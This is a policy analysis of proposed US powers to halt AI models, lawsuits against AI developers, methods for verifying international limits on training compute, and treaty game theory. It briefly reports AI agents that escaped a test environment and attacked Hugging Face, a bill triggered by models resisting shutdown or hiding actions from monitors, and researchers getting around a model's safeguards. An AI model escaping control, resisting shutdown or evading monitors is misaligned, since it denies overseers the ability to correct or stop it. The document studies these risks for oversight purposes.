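The United States has no law written for stopping AI training or release, but the government has already stopped two models with its June export-control letter to Anthropic. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the letter came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government acted under export law, and Anthropic was technically able to comply because it controlled its own servers. But the government had not published criteria for stopping a model or allowing it to restart, so other developers could not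 tell what would prompt a similar letter or how to get it lifted.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Two bipartisan bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create an explicit power to stop a model. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
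|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model has resisted shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors, escaped control, or unintentionally caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Information | Developers report incidents within 15 days | Developers report incidents within 72 hours, and outside reviewers report imminent risks within 72 hours |
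| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Secretary of Commerce |
| What an order can stop | Running the model and access to it | Development, release or internal use |
| Appeal | To the same secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Restart | No rule | First order lapses after 45 days at most; a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable |
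| Highest civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |
| Status | Introduced July 23 | Introduced and sent to committee July 23 |

The Kill Switch Act's strongest provisions cover the technical means of stopping a model. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the system down completely, and those that did not could face penalties of up to $2 million a day. CISA would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model or moving essential services to an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators, and CISA would check that it had complied.

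The bill's trigger is weaker. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could argue that the test was still running. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a company might argue that an unreleased model, which has earned nothing, is exempt. CISA could close this gap, since it may revise the definition of a covered company every year.

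The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed restart rule of these proposals. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment, and without warning if the danger left no time for it. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 more. A final order would require written findings, and each renewal would require new findings based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

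The FRONTIER Act turns one part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft's section on frontier transparency would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. These are duties to report, with deadlines much like California's. The draft also has a weaker status than the two bills, because its sponsors released it in June for discussion.

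The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance. His objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports but would give the federal government a power to halt that no state now has.

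*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that combines a power to block models with a legal duty of care. Under that duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The American AI Security Act, which *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) dates to September 18, would also impose mandatory requirements, unlike the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409.

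None of these proposals had become law by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no bill seemed to have enough support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill this year. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

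### Asking a court to stop a developer

Courts can order companies to stop unlawful conduct, even if Congress never passes an AI law. Two lawsuits from November 2026 use existing law in different ways.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The state can base its case on a specific event and use the court's powers to demand internal documents. A judgment could also make other developers more careful. But the suit came four months after the attack, so it is a poor model for responding to an emergency.

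Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued four days earlier in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

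The nonprofits in this suit seek much more on less specific evidence. Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but do not show that any particular training run is unlawful. If the nonprofits won, a judge without a technical staff would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and when work on them could resume. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so their competitors could continue.

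### Orders that come too late

Under these bills, officials could have received a report of the July attack well after it ended. OpenAI recognized its part on July 20, a week after the attack ended. A report would have been due on July 23 under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, or on August 4 under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit. An order on either date could have prevented a repeat but not the attack itself.

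The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident. That is acceptable for accidents a society can survive and learn from, but too late for a model that has already helped someone release a germ capable of killing billions. The FRONTIER Act also covers "impending" risks, so the secretary could act on a worrying test result. Its outside reviewers would assess the largest developers at least every six months and report new dangers as they found them.

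Only the developer can respond in time to the fastest dangers. A government can require the developer to maintain a shutdown switch and the staff to use it, and can punish it for ignoring an alarm. Officials are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether a developer may resume training after a model escapes or release a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold.

### Acting on weak evidence

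If officials wait for proof, they may act too late to prevent harm, but if they act on every suspicion, they will often stop safe models. Suppose that stopping a model costs *C* and would certainly prevent a possible harm costing *H*. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of that harm is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. If a 45-day halt cost a developer and its customers $5 billion, and the possible harm was $1 trillion, a probability above 0.5 per cent would be enough. If the possible harm was $1 billion in property damage, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, even certainty of harm would not justify the halt.

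These figures are invented, but they show that no single standard of proof suits every case. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk without specifying a probability, so the secretary would have to weigh the size of the harm against the strength of the evidence. The act sensibly allows a short stop on weak evidence and requires written findings before a longer one. The Senate draft moves part of the burden of proof to the developer, which knows its own models best. This would help most where tests can no longer rule out danger.

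A mistaken halt can also make people less safe, as when defenders lost access to Mythos in June. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders that cover only some uses or users, which would avoid part of that harm. Such an order would still be hard to carry out if the developer could not tell its users apart, as Anthropic could not in June.

### Political abuse and industry capture

A president could use a stop power to punish a company that had offended him or to help a competitor. The secrecy of the present testing framework already makes it hard for a company to show that a rival got better treatment. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary "in name only".

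The FRONTIER Act would limit this danger by requiring the secretary to send every order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders. It would also make its own procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction imposed on those grounds outside this procedure. But an official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military users that prompted the June letter.

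The provisional order is another weak point because, except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review one until the secretary had issued a final order. A secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it under the ordinary legal standard. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but 45 days is a long time to keep a company's newest product off the market. The June standoff with Anthropic, by comparison, lasted only 18 days. The Kill Switch Act gives a company quicker access to a court, but its orders have no expiry date, and an appeal fails if the secretary does not answer it within five days.

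Companies could also gain too much influence over the people who are supposed to stop them. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. This does not prove capture, since legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. But in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate in September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

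The FRONTIER Act's reviewers would be only partly independent. The largest developers would hire them, much as companies hire financial auditors, and a reviewer that found too many problems might lose its client. The government would license reviewers and set rules on conflicts of interest, and it could revoke the license of a reviewer that missed serious faults. However, the bill would protect licensed reviewers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

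The bill would also let officials raise its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall outside the law, and officials would need Congress to lower the threshold.

### Open weights and foreign developers

No order can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A FRONTIER Act order would cover altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so other people with copies could keep using them. The Kill Switch Act concerns companies that provide a model as a service. The EU can make a developer withdraw an open model from the market, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

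Officials must therefore be able to use the power before the developer publishes the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a safety report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a model, so officials might first learn of an open model's dangers when they could no longer stop it. Regular reports on models in internal use would give some warning, but they would normally arrive only every three months. Requiring, say, 30 days' notice before the release of the most capable open weights would give officials time to act while placing only a modest burden on developers.

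American officials would also have no practical way to stop Moonshot from training its next model in China. On December 3, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. A single final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days, so halting every leading American developer for that long could use up nearly all of the lead. This is the strongest version of Johnson's objection, but it is much weaker against a two-week pause to repair a broken shutdown system, or an order that stops one company's unsafe model while others continue. For a halt of a year or more, the United States would need China to stop too, and each government would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

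## Verifying compliance, from nuclear inspections to AI chips

Governments have checked each other's weapons for decades, and most proposals for verifying an AI agreement borrow from that experience. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that people who borrow from it often confuse two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms-control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons, for instance to confirm that neither has more missiles than agreed. A joint American and Chinese pause in AI training would be closer to arms control, but the IAEA's counting methods are more detailed.

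### How nuclear safeguards work

A country under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. For each accounting period they calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships out 7,900, it should end with 600. If it ends with 592, 8 kilograms are missing. This accounting is easy at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that contain the material. A plant that handles powders and liquids has to measure them, and an error of 0.5 per cent on 8,000 kilograms is 40 kilograms, five times the missing amount.

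Inspectors therefore supplement bookkeeping with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras in storage areas. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways to cheat, such as falsifying records, swapping real fuel for dummies and borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection. Random checks make cheating riskier. If a country has replaced 10 of 100 fuel assemblies with dummies, an inspector who tests seven at random has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one.

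How often inspectors visit depends on how much material a bomb requires and how fast a country could convert it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, if it had already built and tested everything else.

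| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. The agency may allow more time in a country where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

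These quantities depend partly on budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford. If the American figure is right, a country could divert enough plutonium for a bomb and stay below the amount inspections aim to detect.

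### Iran before and after 2015

Counting declared material does not reveal undeclared sites. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed a secret Iranian nuclear program. Iran had begun investing in it several years earlier, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Once the IAEA knew where to look, it found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but it reported them to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

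The IAEA already knew about this weakness. It had started a program in 1993 to strengthen safeguards, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activity. But countries choose whether to accept the protocol, and Iran had not signed it when the secret came out.

Inspections worked much better under the 2015 nuclear deal, although the deal itself failed. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, or a tenth of a significant quantity. The IAEA confirmed that Iran complied after the deal took effect in January 2016, and Iran kept complying for about a year after the United States withdrew in 2018. When Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019, the inspectors confirmed that too.

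### Chemical, biological and missile treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors visit chemical plants routinely, watch countries destroy their stockpiles, and investigate accusations. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The system did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, or from obstructing the inspectors. But the inspectors documented both, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights.

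The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Members report on themselves and consult one another if they suspect a violation. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large weapons program until defectors exposed it. Members later negotiated a verification system, but the United States rejected it, partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets. Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

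The most intrusive checks between rivals came with the American and Soviet missile treaties. Under START I, each country kept inspectors around the clock at certain plants in the other, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before.

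Missile treaties are in one respect a better precedent for AI than the IAEA, because the United States and China, as recognized nuclear-weapon states, have never accepted full IAEA safeguards. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions about them cover only "selected facilities". Under an AI agreement, both governments would therefore have to accept more civilian inspection than they do for nuclear energy.

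### The footprint of a training run

AI chips share some of the features that make plutonium easy to control. They are specialized objects that inspectors can count, and few places can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. But the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so working out how it is being used is more like inspecting a biology laboratory.

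Most proposals begin with a threshold for training compute, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP in the FRONTIER Act. To see what inspectors would be looking for, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages in practice:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 2.9 million chip-days
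- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment = about 40 megawatts

A 40-megawatt installation uses enough power to supply more than 30,000 American homes, and it is hard to miss if it stands alone. But satellite pictures cannot reliably distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or even from some other industrial buildings. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret sites might work above 50,000 chips, but this run needs fewer. A developer can also make the installation smaller or spread it across several sites.

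| Change | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 for 100 days | 40 MW |
| Chips five times as fast, using twice the power | 5,800 for 100 days | 16 MW |
| Better algorithms that need a tenth of the compute | 2,900 for 100 days | 4 MW |
| Both | 580 for 100 days | 1.6 MW |
| A patient developer | 2,900 for 1,000 days | 4 MW |
| Work split among 29 sites | 1,000 per site for 100 days | 1.4 MW per site |

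A training run on faster chips or across more sites still uses 10²⁶ FLOP, so it breaks the rule even if nobody notices. But better algorithms can take an equally capable model below the threshold, as could happen under the FRONTIER Act.

Splitting the work across data centers is harder because chips that train one model have to exchange updates constantly, so companies that aren't hiding their work prefer to put the chips in a few large data centers. A government hiding a violation might split the work anyway, and methods for training across distant sites are improving. If an agreement exempted data centers with 5,000 chips or fewer, six of them could complete the run in about 100 days.

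### Nine ways to check

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superintelligence and so has a reason to hope that verification is possible. They nevertheless acknowledge that most of the methods they examined need years of research, though they say that generous access for inspectors can often substitute for technology. The table gives their 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to prepare if governments strongly supported the work.

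| Method | What it can detect | Time to prepare | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Chips that owners cannot account for | Under a year | Moderate: owners disclose what they have and where |
| Inspections and cameras in data centers | Chips that someone has removed, added or altered | Possible now, with up to two years for full monitoring | High: foreign inspectors enter the building |
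| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved to another region | 2–4 years | Low: the signal gives only a rough position |
| Limits on data between groups of chips | Training that needs thousands of connected chips | Under a year | Moderate: inspectors see the cables but no code |
| Power and activity patterns | A change from approved work to something else | Under two years | High at first, while inspectors read the code, then low |
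| Re-running samples of declared work | False claims about what the chips did | 1–5 years | High, unless a trusted data center can keep the code secret |
| Tamper-proof monitor beside each chip | Forbidden operations or connections | 2–5 years | Low in daily use, but someone has to install it |
| Satellites and spying | Large construction projects, and some secret programs | Already in use | Needs no consent |
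| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know about | Under a year | Moderate: foreign officials question staff in private |

The report assumes the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars. Ideally, verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, so that a 100-day run would take over 27 years. A method that makes cheating only 20 per cent more expensive would hardly deter such a state, though several weaker methods together might.

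### Counting chips

A registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If better algorithms mean the country needs to move only 2,900, inspectors need a sample of more than 1,000 for the same chance.

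An operator could bring removed chips back for an inspection, just as countries can borrow nuclear material to pass one. Scher and Thiergart therefore also want cameras pointed at the chips and joint checks at the exits, modeled on START I. They would prefer governments to concentrate AI chips in fewer buildings, away from military bases and ordinary servers, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the inspection. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

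Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Virginia gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 12,000 kilometers from Virginia, because a message there and back takes at least 80 milliseconds. Delaying the answer can only make a chip appear farther away.

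The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a cheap device in Virginia could then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Some current chips, including the H100, contain such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys would be secure against a determined state that had the chip. There is probably more reason for doubt now than in 2024, because AI models now find thousands of software flaws. Designers can use the same models to check a chip for flaws before shipping it, but they cannot easily replace chips they have already sold.

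### Checking what the chips are doing

A complete shutdown is the easiest to verify, because a data center that draws no power is not training anything. But it would cut off hospitals and businesses that use AI, so most agreements would have to allow the use of chips to run existing models but ban their use to train large new ones.

One promising method relies on the fact that training a model requires far more communication between chips than running one. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. A group of that size can run many models, but at the H100's speed it would take about 62 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations on its own. With the faster chips and better algorithms in the footprint table, however, it could train an equally capable model in about 15 months.

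The groups could try to train a model together over the slow connections. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 2 terabytes. That takes 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, and ordinary training needs many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry 250,000 tokens of text per second, so customers would hardly notice the limit unless they wanted images or video.

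New training methods could get around much of this. If a developer compressed the updates a hundredfold and needed only 1,000 exchanges, the exchanges would take about 230 days. Inspectors could cut the limit to a tenth, which would stretch this to more than six years but leave less room for serving customers. Reinforcement learning is another gap, because much of it consists of models making huge numbers of attempts at a task. A small group of chips can do this, and it looks much like serving customers.

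Chips also draw power differently during training than during ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart expect that a cheater could disguise the difference by making training perhaps 20 per cent less efficient. An inspector would be harder to fool after reading the code for an approved task and recording the chips' power use while they ran it. The inspector would then watch only the power readings, and would ask to see the code again if they changed. The inspector would still have to be sure that the chips were running the code shown for inspection.

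Re-running parts of a training run gives more detailed evidence. The developer keeps the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages of the run. An inspector then repeats some segments of the run in a data center that both governments trust. If the developer had faked 50 of 1,000 segments, repeating 60 at random would catch at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time, using 6 per cent of the original computing. The method can confirm almost any fact about a run, including which data the developer used. But it puts the company's most valuable secrets in one building, and no data center yet exists that the American and Chinese governments would both trust with them.

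A country would combine these checks in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A million chips provide 100 million chip-days in 100 days, and a forbidden run uses 2.9 million of them. The country would therefore have to account for about 97 per cent of its chips' time before inspectors could rule out a violation. If the run needed only a tenth of the compute, the figure would rise to 99.7 per cent. Honest records may not be that precise. Chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could claim repetition that never happened, and 20 such claims would hide the 10²⁶ operations of a forbidden run.

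The tamper-proof monitor might make much of this unnecessary. A small, secure computer, sealed in a box with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's activity and block forbidden work. Tampering with the box would destroy the chip. Inspectors would not need to know where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips, so a program that began now might finish in late 2028 or 2029. Each government would also have to be convinced that the other had not built a backdoor into the device, which may take longer than the engineering.

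### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

People revealed both Iran's secret program and the Soviet one. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be critical if governments need verification soon, because they require no new technology and can reveal violations that nobody thought to design a sensor for. Whistleblowers would need strong protections, such as guaranteed asylum and a reporting channel the state cannot monitor.

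AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff, examine hardware and read company data would make it "extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed". This is convincing for a company's known offices and data centers, but much less so for a secret government site, where no inspector would be present and staff might face prison for talking.

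Whistleblowing works best against projects that need many people. If 200 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the few hundred to few thousand experts able to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, since a country might struggle to run a secret program without them. Both methods get weaker as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people.

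### What American and Chinese researchers have agreed on

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on November 24, brought together Chinese and Western researchers. It sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treats them as complementary. It also examines how to turn a broad goal, such as "no dangerous AI," into a claim that somebody can check, such as "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at these 12 data centers since March."

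The paper finds that the methods "vary in maturity", and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussions with governments and companies. It expects verification to expand what the two countries can cooperate on, and considers how they could develop the tools in a way both trust. It also says that more capable systems may require more ambitious methods.

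The United States and the Soviet Union tested verification tools together before agreeing to rely on them in a treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar trial for AI might use one ordinary data center in each country, running nothing secret. Each side could try to cheat and see whether the other noticed.

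Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. Panda finds that, in the history of nuclear verification, the main obstacles were political. Both can be right, and together they are a reason to do the technical work on verification before governments want a treaty. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that by September the two countries had only reached the stage of proposing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents.

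### What nobody can verify yet

Chips already sold are the largest gap in the physical record. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart put their number in the millions and knew of no central system for tracking them. Manufacturers' sales records would help to find many of these chips, but would not show later resale or smuggling. If 5 million chips exist and a registry finds 99 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. New chips will eventually make the old ones less important, but the later a registry starts, the more chips it will miss.

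Models that already exist are even harder to track. A model's weights fit on a disk, so a government could declare one copy and hide another. Strict security can keep weights inside a building that inspectors watch, but only if it was in place before anyone made a copy, so it can't contain open-weight models, which are already public.

A secure chip can help inspectors check that the model a company is using is the one they tested. The chip can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test and again during real use. If the fingerprints match, the models are the same. In 2024, Nvidia's secure mode for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, but a frontier model needs more than one. A matching fingerprint also does not show that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could during the test.

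Research on algorithms leaves the least evidence for inspectors to find. In a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Inspectors could look for the training runs by counting chips. But a researcher can develop a better training method with a few hundred chips, or test it while doing permitted work, and then describe it to a colleague. Inspectors might learn of the method only after somebody had used it.

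## Agreements between states on frontier AI

Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but a government will comply with an agreement only if complying seems better than racing ahead. In 2026 governments signed several declarations about frontier AI but no treaty that limits its development. A simple model shows what such a treaty would need to provide for governments to comply.

### When cheating pays

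Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back dangerous AI development and racing ahead. Each cell of the table lists the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

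The numbers hold only if leaders value winning the race more than shared restraint. If they thought even the winner would probably lose control of its AI, the payoff for winning might fall from 4 to 2. Each state would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the remaining problem would be whether they trusted each other to do so. Evidence about the danger can therefore change which agreements states are willing to sign.

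Under an agreement with inspections, a state that races in secret risks being caught. Let *G* be what the state gains by cheating if it isn't caught, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *d* the probability that they do. Both *G* and *L* are measured relative to keeping the agreement.

expected gain from cheating = (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*

Cheating pays when this is above zero. That happens when *G* is greater than *d* × (*G* + *L*), or in other words when

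*d* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

In the table, a state that cheats without being caught gets 4 instead of 3, so *G* is 1. If inspectors catch it, the other state starts racing again and the cheating state gets 1 instead of 3, so *L* is 2. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one third, and good inspectors could probably detect cheating more often than that.

But suppose that leaders expect a secret lead in AI to bring lasting military and economic dominance, so *G* is 8. The threshold rises to 8 ÷ 10, or 80 per cent. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats, the expected gain from cheating is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2, and the state cheats. To deter the state at that detection rate, other states would have to raise *L* from 2 to more than 5.3, for instance by adding heavy sanctions.

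The formula also assumes that a state loses its whole gain when inspectors catch it, but whether it does depends on when they catch it. A state that has already finished training can keep the model. If it keeps half of its gain of 8 and then loses 2, it comes out 2 ahead even if detection is certain. Inspectors therefore have to find a forbidden training run before it finishes.

The model also leaves out other factors. A company may break an agreement without its government knowing. Leaders have to guess at *G* and *d*, and an optimistic leader may cheat even when the true values make compliance the better choice. Inspectors can accuse an innocent state, which makes compliance less attractive. Some omitted factors favor agreement, since two countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose than they would in the single round the model considers.

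A state may also cheat out of fear. If A suspects that B is already racing in secret, A can expect a payoff of 0 from holding back and 1 from racing. Inspections help even if they never catch anyone, because they let a state that is complying prove it.

### Five kinds of agreement

Most proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI resemble one of five designs.

| Design | Members | Powers | Enforcement |
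|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and inspection body | Potentially every country | Sets standards, checks compliance, calls states together in a crisis | Publicity, and appeals to the UN Security Council |
| Licensing regime | Countries that accept common rules | National regulators license developers, and an international body checks the regulators | Members restrict trade with countries that do not qualify |
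| Single joint developer | States that fund and run it | Carries out all of the most advanced development | Members ban that work everywhere else |
| Treaty that halts frontier development | The United States and China first, then others | Caps training and bans some research | Inspections, sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
| US–China bargain | Two states | Anything from incident alerts to limits on training | Each side can resume if the other cheats |

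A standards and inspection body is the design with the most official support. Like the IAEA, it would depend on the Security Council to punish violations, which is a serious weakness for AI because the United States and China could each veto any punishment. Supporters can answer that accurate information is useful even without punishment, because it reassures states that might otherwise race out of fear and gives other governments grounds for their own sanctions. But the United States and China would have to agree to admit the inspectors, because the body would have no power to compel them.

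Under a licensing regime, a developer would need permission to train or release a model above some threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI when he addressed the Security Council in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). But a government that hopes its own companies will win has a reason to license them too easily. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries rather than companies, and that members refuse imports that depend on AI from countries without a certificate. A country with a careless regulator could then lose its export markets. This threat is credible against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States would hurt the members nearly as much as the target.

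In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everybody else. Inspectors who found a large training run anywhere else would know it was prohibited without having to judge whether it was safe. The consortium would have no lawful competitor, so it could wait for safety research.

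The United States, as the leading country, has the most to lose from this plan, because it would have to hand its advantage to an organization it shared with China. As with a world government, whoever gained control of the consortium would have no rival to restrain them. The proposal addresses these risks through joint control and shared benefits, so that no member could use the AI alone. That would be hard to guarantee, because the computers would have to be in some country, whose army could seize them, and scientists who went home would take what they had learned with them.

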